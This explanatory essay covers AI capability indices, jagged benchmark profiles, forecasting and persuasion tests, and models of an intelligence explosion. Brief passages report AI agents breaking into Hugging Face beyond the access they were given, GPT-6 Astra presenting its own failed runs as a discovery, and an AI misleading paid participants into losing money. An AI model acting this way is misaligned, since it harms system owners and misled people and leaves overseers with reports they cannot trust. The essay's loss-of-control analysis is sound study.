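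Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index began, the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete roughly doubled with every five points. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. A different formula could stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others without changing the order of the models. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for judging whether progress is speeding up.

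In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for abilities beyond general capability in the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation, and most of the others were no larger than random data would produce. The second was borderline. It gave positive weight to agent tasks and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

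Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as weak evidence that training in one area does not fully carry over to others.

### Why do the scores rise together?

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can produce a strong general factor even when abilities are otherwise unrelated. Suppose four models from 2024 score either 20 or 30 percent on coding and either 20 or 30 percent on history, with one model for each combination. Four models from 2026 follow the same pattern with scores of 70 and 80 percent. Within either year, a model's coding score doesn't help predict its history score. But across all eight models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.96, and a single component captures 98 percent of the variation.

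Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, corrected for this by fitting a trend line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model scored above or below it. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Release dates therefore explain some of the pattern, but models that score above the trend on one benchmark still tend to do so on the others.

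Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. It accounts for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group includes models that reason at length before answering. But it has only four models, and even random scores from so few would produce a large first component. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

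Model size may also partly explain why abilities rise together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected size. In the simplest analysis, one factor explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. When Kearns included size and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 percent. But using the curves without including size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent. The switch to curves, not the adjustment for size, therefore seems to be why one factor no longer dominated.

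Adjusting for size can also remove part of the general ability that researchers want to measure, if larger models do better because their size makes them better general learners. Developers also tend to train their larger and newer models on better data, and neither study could separate out the effect of that data.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AI history has examples of both separate and shared abilities. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised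 programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI suggests distinguishing the two possibilities by testing models on something unusual that they were not trained on. If one general ability determines performance on every task, the models with the highest general scores should also do best on the new test. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so it is hard for them to confirm that a test is new to the models.

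A company could test this more directly by training two models of the same size with the same amount of computing, giving one extra practice at programming and the other more ordinary text. If the extra practice also improved the first model's chemistry and legal reasoning, that would favour the deep explanation, whereas an improvement in programming alone would favour the contingent one.

The answer affects how fast AI is likely to improve at work that nobody has trained it to do. If the contingent explanation is right, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and broad progress depends on continued investment. Epoch AI notes that developers are spending heavily on training environments for particular industries. That spending is some evidence for this explanation, but practice in those environments could still improve other abilities.

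### Jagged profiles

Models can show a strong general factor and still be much better at some tasks than others. Correlations depend on whether the models that lead on one test also lead on another, not on how high the scores are. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower on office work than on mathematics, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, even though every model would be much weaker at office work.

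*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) focuses on levels of ability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, Krakauer reports. The definition draws on a theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing. By this standard, a system with a poor memory falls short of AGI even if it is brilliant at mathematics. The general factor, by contrast, can be equally strong among weak models and brilliant ones.

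Three well-known tests show how unevenly AI has improved. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many academic subjects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

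| Test | Best early score | Best later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

AI systems did badly on all three tests in 2025 and much better by late 2026, but their scores rose far more in mathematics than in freelance work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, in a comparison that Anthropic published in November.

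Percentages on different tests do not share a scale, so each score has to be compared with human performance. Most professional mathematicians would fail most FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, whereas a professional had already completed each project in the Remote Labor Index. Relative to people, GPT-6 Astra is far stronger at the mathematics than at the Remote Labor Index projects. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

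Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly in two large steps, to about 16 percent with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 and to 41.3 percent with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Better models were one cause, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the July results also used better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and check its work. The index therefore measures the combined result, which is what clients care about, rather than the models alone.

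How strictly a test counts success also affects how jagged a profile looks. Suppose each project has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 on only 12 percent of projects. If its success rate on each requirement rises to 97 percent, it will complete 54 percent. A modest improvement in quality can therefore look like a sudden leap when a test counts only finished projects.

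AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects that would take people several weeks, illustrates the strict approach. Models have to search thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts for the information they need. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks. No model met even half of the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks.

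### How well does one number predict performance on a new task?

In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, models usually rank in nearly the same order on a single benchmark as on the index. The median correlation is 0.90, but the values range from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures overstate how well the index would predict results on a new test, because the index already includes the benchmarks it is compared with. Some of these benchmarks also cover models released many years apart, which makes a high correlation more likely.

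Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, meaning it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to do. It scores 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although GPT-6 Astra's general score is two points higher. The general index clearly separates GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5, which is 16 points lower, but someone using it to choose between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 for a software job would pick the model with the lower software score.

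Its limits are even clearer on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

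The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

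In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the general index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor level at analysing a data centre.

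One organisation's tasks are not enough to show how large such differences are across the economy. But a 17-point difference between models with nearly equal general scores makes the index a poor guide for an employer choosing between them. For an unfamiliar task, a general score gives a reasonable first guess about whether a newer generation of model will beat an older one. It is much less useful for comparing the best models of the same month, or for deciding whether either can do the job unsupervised.

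Many of the gaps are closing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. But researchers keep designing new tests around what the best models still do badly, and Epoch AI suspects that tests with low scores attract more attention. Some apparent weaknesses last because the tests keep getting harder, but open-ended work was still a real weakness in November 2026.

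## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Test scores measure capability, but most fears about superintelligence concern what AI could do to the world. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue for studying power, and say that most human power comes from outside the brain. Human biology has barely changed since prehistoric times, but advances in knowledge, tools and organisation have enabled people to alter the planet's climate. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

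In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the worry about superintelligence as a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of human control. They expect capability to rise indefinitely, so they want to stop capable systems from gaining much power, for instance by giving each one access only to what its job requires. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that such barriers would last. They concentrate on alignment, which means trying to ensure that even a very powerful system would not act against human interests.

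The historical argument shows how much tools and knowledge can add while brains stay the same. Recorded history contains no example of a better brain, so the argument cannot show how much one would add, and the effect might be large.

Capability can also bring power. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used their skill at finding weaknesses in software to gain access that nobody had given them. That skill helps much less with getting a bridge built or a law passed.

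### Three limits on human performance

In slides for a World Bank talk about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability. Computation limits people in chess, the task itself limits them in writing, and missing knowledge limits them in medical research. He argues that most tasks are not like chess.

People lose to chess programs because they cannot calculate as fast. As Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* explains, chess has simple, fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. Translating a document or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge as on fast calculation.

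Other tasks limit everyone, however clever. Suppose that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always gives heads a 70 percent chance will average

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 60 percent will average 0.22. Knowing the coin's exact bias would lower that average by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining 0.21 irreducible error, which comes from the randomness of the event. Writing presumably has a similar ceiling, because a letter that is already clear and accurate can only get so much better.

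Progress in medical research often requires facts that nobody knows yet. However hard researchers think, they cannot be certain whether a new drug damages the liver until someone gives it to patients and waits for the results.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that performance in some areas, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain, would have a ceiling even with unlimited cognitive ability. Small errors that grow over time can create such a ceiling. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

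It isn't always obvious which limit applies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety restricted how quickly they could learn on real roads. Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On his account, the cars were slow to learn because they needed too much data, and future systems may need far less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since teenagers have already spent some 16 years watching things move. But it does show that some limits that seem to come from a lack of available knowledge may come from how inefficiently the learner uses data.

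AI could become much more powerful than humans even if it can only slightly outperform them. The writer Gwern makes this point against the argument that computational limits will keep AI close to human performance, objecting that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate returns. For example, a trader who makes 10,000 even-money bets of the same size, with a 51 percent chance of winning each, has about a 98 percent chance of finishing ahead, even though the trader's skill is almost impossible to notice on any single bet.

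### How far ahead are chess programs?

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest human chess rating ever as 2882, achieved by Magnus Carlsen, and puts the best programs above 3600. At his peak, Carlsen would be 718 points behind a program rated 3600. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, his expected score per game would be 1 / (1 + 10^1.795), or about 0.016, compared with 0.5 against an equal player. That is roughly three draws and no wins in a hundred games. The figure is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

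Chess ratings compare players with each other but don't measure how close any of them is to perfect play. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses handicaps instead. When computers first overtook the best humans, a head start of one pawn was enough to put the human back in front. Programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, so human champions had been far from perfect play even after centuries of study.

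Chess also supports the claim that people become more capable as their tools improve. Stafford describes a study of 125 years of professional tournaments, which found that players increasingly chose the move a computer rates best. The improvement sped up among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn from strong programs at home. But these players are still far weaker than the programs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its recommendations.

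They think few real tasks reward speed this much. In those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep overall control.

### Two predictions and a dispute about the human ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor make their view testable with predictions about two tasks in which they believe trained people already perform nearly as well as possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

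Alexander agreed that irreducible error exists but saw no reason to place it at the human level, since evolution did not select humans for the most accurate forecasting possible. The best forecasting performance has also kept improving. In 1980, professional pundits were the obvious candidates for the best forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and better ways of combining forecasts then allowed crowds to beat individuals. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the best performance so far for the limit.

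Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander had misread them as making a claim about biology. They think irreducible error can change over time. Better polling reduces it, and AI may help people become better forecasters. They argue that forecasting requires fairly simple calculations, so a trained team with simple software can do nearly as well as anyone could with the same data.

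This reply makes it important to specify which tools the humans may use. A team that can consult the best AI forecaster can always copy its answer, so the AI could never beat the team by much and the prediction could hardly fail. Testing the prediction properly therefore requires limiting the team to the "simple automated tools" in the original wording.

### Can AI outpredict the best human forecasters?

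The closest thing to a direct test is a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In early 2026, 173 AI bots answered 297 forecasting questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into a team forecast for each question, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer.

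On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave the actual outcome a 50 percent chance and the professionals gave it 61 percent, the bots score about −20. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons:

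| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then almost caught up with the professionals. The results for 2026 are too uncertain to show which team was better. In spring, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer implies a margin of error of about six points. The bots also needed to work as a team. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

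ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result by a weaker method. It scores forecasters on questions about future events and adjusts for difficulty, so it can compare people and AI systems that answered different questions. In 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a set of 200 questions. By October 2025 the lead had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points, which the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates to about a year of AI progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

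The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with those old forecasts rather than with people forecasting now. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster adds that with so many AI systems entered, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

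Some questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined whether any forecaster had beaten that price. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price and none did reliably better. The superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system came closest. Their parity on these questions may mean only that both stayed close to the market price.

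*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed that an AI system could match expert forecasters on ForecastBench, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, concluded that none of the evidence so far had ruled out statistical noise or leaks. A leak can occur when researchers test a system on past events and its web searches turn up the answer. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking only about future events.

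Its tournaments are therefore the better evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They match most of its wording, since the humans were trained and worked as a team. But the questions also covered business, technology and sport, so the overall score is not a clean test of geopolitical forecasting. The bots did as well as the humans but no better, so the prediction still holds, though by a much smaller margin than in 2025.

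Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that they are now close. On August 20, a bot led that summer's Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a "great test case" and expects a decisive answer within two years. If AI levels off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too.

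### How much better could forecasts get?

Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasting accuracy may be close to its ceiling. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 percent on American football games and 6 percent on films' box office receipts. Alexander objects that sports leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep games uncertain, and that geopolitics has proved more predictable. He gives a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best humans.

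But he expects "far beyond" to mean a modest improvement. He imagines a prediction market, dominated by very good human forecasters, that gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will happen. By rough analogy with past advances in forecasting and chess, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average put the chance at between 54 and 62 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor set no threshold for "meaningfully" outperforming people, so it is unclear whether this would count.

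A small edge can still be worth a lot to someone who can use it often. The founder of a forecasting start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He did not think he could repeat that growth starting from $2 million, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals were using similar systems. The limit was now the amount of money on the other side of the bets, not any decline in the AI's skill.

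### Can AI persuade people to act against their own interests?

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because participants in an experiment must have something to lose if they are persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* on these grounds. Some participants in that study only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

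The same criticism applies to a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, because the participants lost nothing by changing their minds. In the experiment, 900 people debated social and political issues with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

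In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a test closer to the prediction's wording. They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 1,242 participants, people followed the AI's suggestion about 8 percentage points more often than a human's, and about 10 points more often when the suggestion was wrong. Participants whom the AI misled earned less money as a result.

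A 2024 AI model was better than paid amateurs at getting people to make choices that cost them money. But the participants did not know the advice was bad, and the sums were small. The prediction is about trained persuaders, such as experienced salespeople, and the dangers that worry people involve much larger sacrifices. Ethics boards would probably not approve an experiment in which participants could lose their savings, so this part of the prediction may remain untested for longer than the part about forecasting.

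### What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and announced it in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Another proof of that version, made without AI, appeared on the same day. AI systems had already solved other important open problems by August, and de Neufville cited this that month as a reason for no longer doubting that language models could produce new insights near the frontiers of human knowledge.

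The mathematical results of 2026 count against the claim that machines can far surpass people only in simple games. Mathematics has no small board or short list of legal moves, and finding a proof can require new concepts. But as in chess, a computer can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. A proof checker such as Lean checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

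Suppose that an AI system has only one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^5,000 = 99.3 percent

The checker then picks out the correct proofs. Without it, someone would have to find about five correct proofs among 4,995 wrong ones. Making many attempts can therefore compensate for a low success rate, but only where the results are easy to check.

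A medical researcher with 5,000 candidate drugs has no such checker, and neither does a finance minister with 5,000 possible tax reforms. The minister can try only a few, and even then nobody will see what would have happened without them. Forecasting falls in between, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but this can take months or years.

These results suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor were right to distinguish chess from medicine but may have underestimated how many tasks are like chess. Programming is partly like chess because a developer can run a program to see whether it works, but running it does not always show whether it does what the client needed.

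Proving the Riemann hypothesis would give nobody much power directly. Working software can have effects as soon as someone runs it, and the kind of search that produces it can also find ways to break into other people's computers. Some AI research is similar, because a developer can train a small model with a new method and measure within hours or days whether it does better.

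## Could AI improve itself without limit?

A loop of self-improvement depends only on skill at AI research, so it could start even if intelligence consists of many separate abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the paper's condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

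Economists who model the loop also avoid measuring intelligence, usually by measuring software efficiency, which is how much useful work a fixed set of computers can do. If a new algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, efficiency has doubled. Efficiency has a natural unit, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that a growth curve needs a scale for its vertical axis is weaker here. The objection applies again when the new researchers are cleverer rather than more numerous, because someone then has to decide how many extra copies the improvement is worth.

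### A simple model of the loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two researchers. If each doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need a month and a half to write the next three, and every later doubling is quicker still. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

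Real researchers also duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them rarely make progress twice as fast. A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 allows for this:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency and R is research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 30 percent unless research effort rises.

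While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of computers, R grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates, as Good's explosion requires, only if r = λ / β is above 1. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

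Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Here are two cases with λ = 0.6, followed for ten doublings, which add up to roughly a thousandfold gain:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 7% less | 15% more |
| Boost to progress from extra research effort after ten doublings | 64-fold | 64-fold |
| Drag from harder ideas after ten doublings | 32-fold | 256-fold |
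| Time for the whole gain, in first doubling times | about 7.5 | about 20 |

If the first doubling takes a month, the thousandfold gain takes seven and a half months when r is 1.2 and 20 months when r is 0.75, so even a loop that is slowing down can change software enormously in under two years. If the slower loop's first doubling took 11 days instead of a month, it would finish at the same time as the faster one. The loop's starting speed can therefore matter as much as whether it accelerates.

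### What is the value of r?

Ideas can get much harder to find without pushing r below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The philosopher David Thorstad cites this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) as a reason to expect self-improvement to slow down. But the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson put r for computing hardware at 5 to 7, though they think the figures may be somewhat too high. If chips had been able to do all the research on better chips, and nothing else had been scarce, progress would have accelerated.

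For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, which compare the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. The central estimates run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Image recognition, which has some of the best data, has a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson settled on 1 to 4. They then cut this to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed.

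Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, sets out the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
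| Bigger computers no longer open up easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns to research worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is sensitive to every step. Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate to allow for more capable models, but the experiments they trusted most suggested a factor of about 1.7. Using 1.7 would have lowered the final estimate to almost exactly 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60 percent.

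Even with r at 1.2, the acceleration they predict is gentle. They allow for the fixed supply of computing power by halving the effect of extra research labour, so each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Most of the speed-up comes at the start, when they expect full automation of AI research to make software progress about eight times as fast. A year at that pace would produce eight years' worth of software progress, or about four years' worth of overall AI progress, since they attribute half of recent gains to computing power. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of overall progress into one year at about 60 percent, and more than ten at about 20 percent.

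### Estimates from 2026

A weakness of these models is their assumption that enough mediocre researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli therefore splits r in two. One version measures how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do, and the other measures how quickly the remaining tasks pass from people to AI. Both have to exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks that people still do limit progress, and if it only learns to do more tasks, the same computers are spread over more work.

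Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks using data from METR, an evaluation organisation. METR measures the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. After removing the share of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli reaches a central estimate of 3.45, well above the threshold.

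Running costs are the tighter constraint. AI systems of a given quality become about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and an explosion followed in 49 percent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs came from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The biggest unknown is how quickly AI becomes more efficient. Estimates range from about 9 percent a year to more than tripling every year, and knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

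Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in terms a company could measure. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. The researchers assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop can then sustain itself only if those 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

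Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. They took Anthropic engineers' own estimate that Claude makes them four times as productive and spread it over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. They think the engineers very probably overestimated, so the true average may be lower still. But the average covers more than a year, and recent gains seem to help research more than earlier ones did. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but might soon do so.

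Neither 1.07 nor 9 percent is precise enough to settle the question. Tadepalli had to divide efficiency growth from 2024 and 2025 by staff growth measured over a longer period, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of their computing power goes to AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that more calculations with such data will not help much. A company could learn more by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing how much progress each one made. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers in place of people to make the experiment cheaper.

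### Would computing power hold the loop back?

AI research takes computing power as well as thought, because someone has to train models to find out whether an idea works. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that thinking and computing power carry equal weight in research, that computing power stays fixed, and that the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold:

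- With an elasticity of 2, research effort grows about thirtyfold.
- With an elasticity of 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, it grows tenfold.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, it slightly less than doubles.

In the last case, even a trillion AI researchers could not more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that with any elasticity below 1, an explosion requires ideas to come so easily that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. They consider this implausible.

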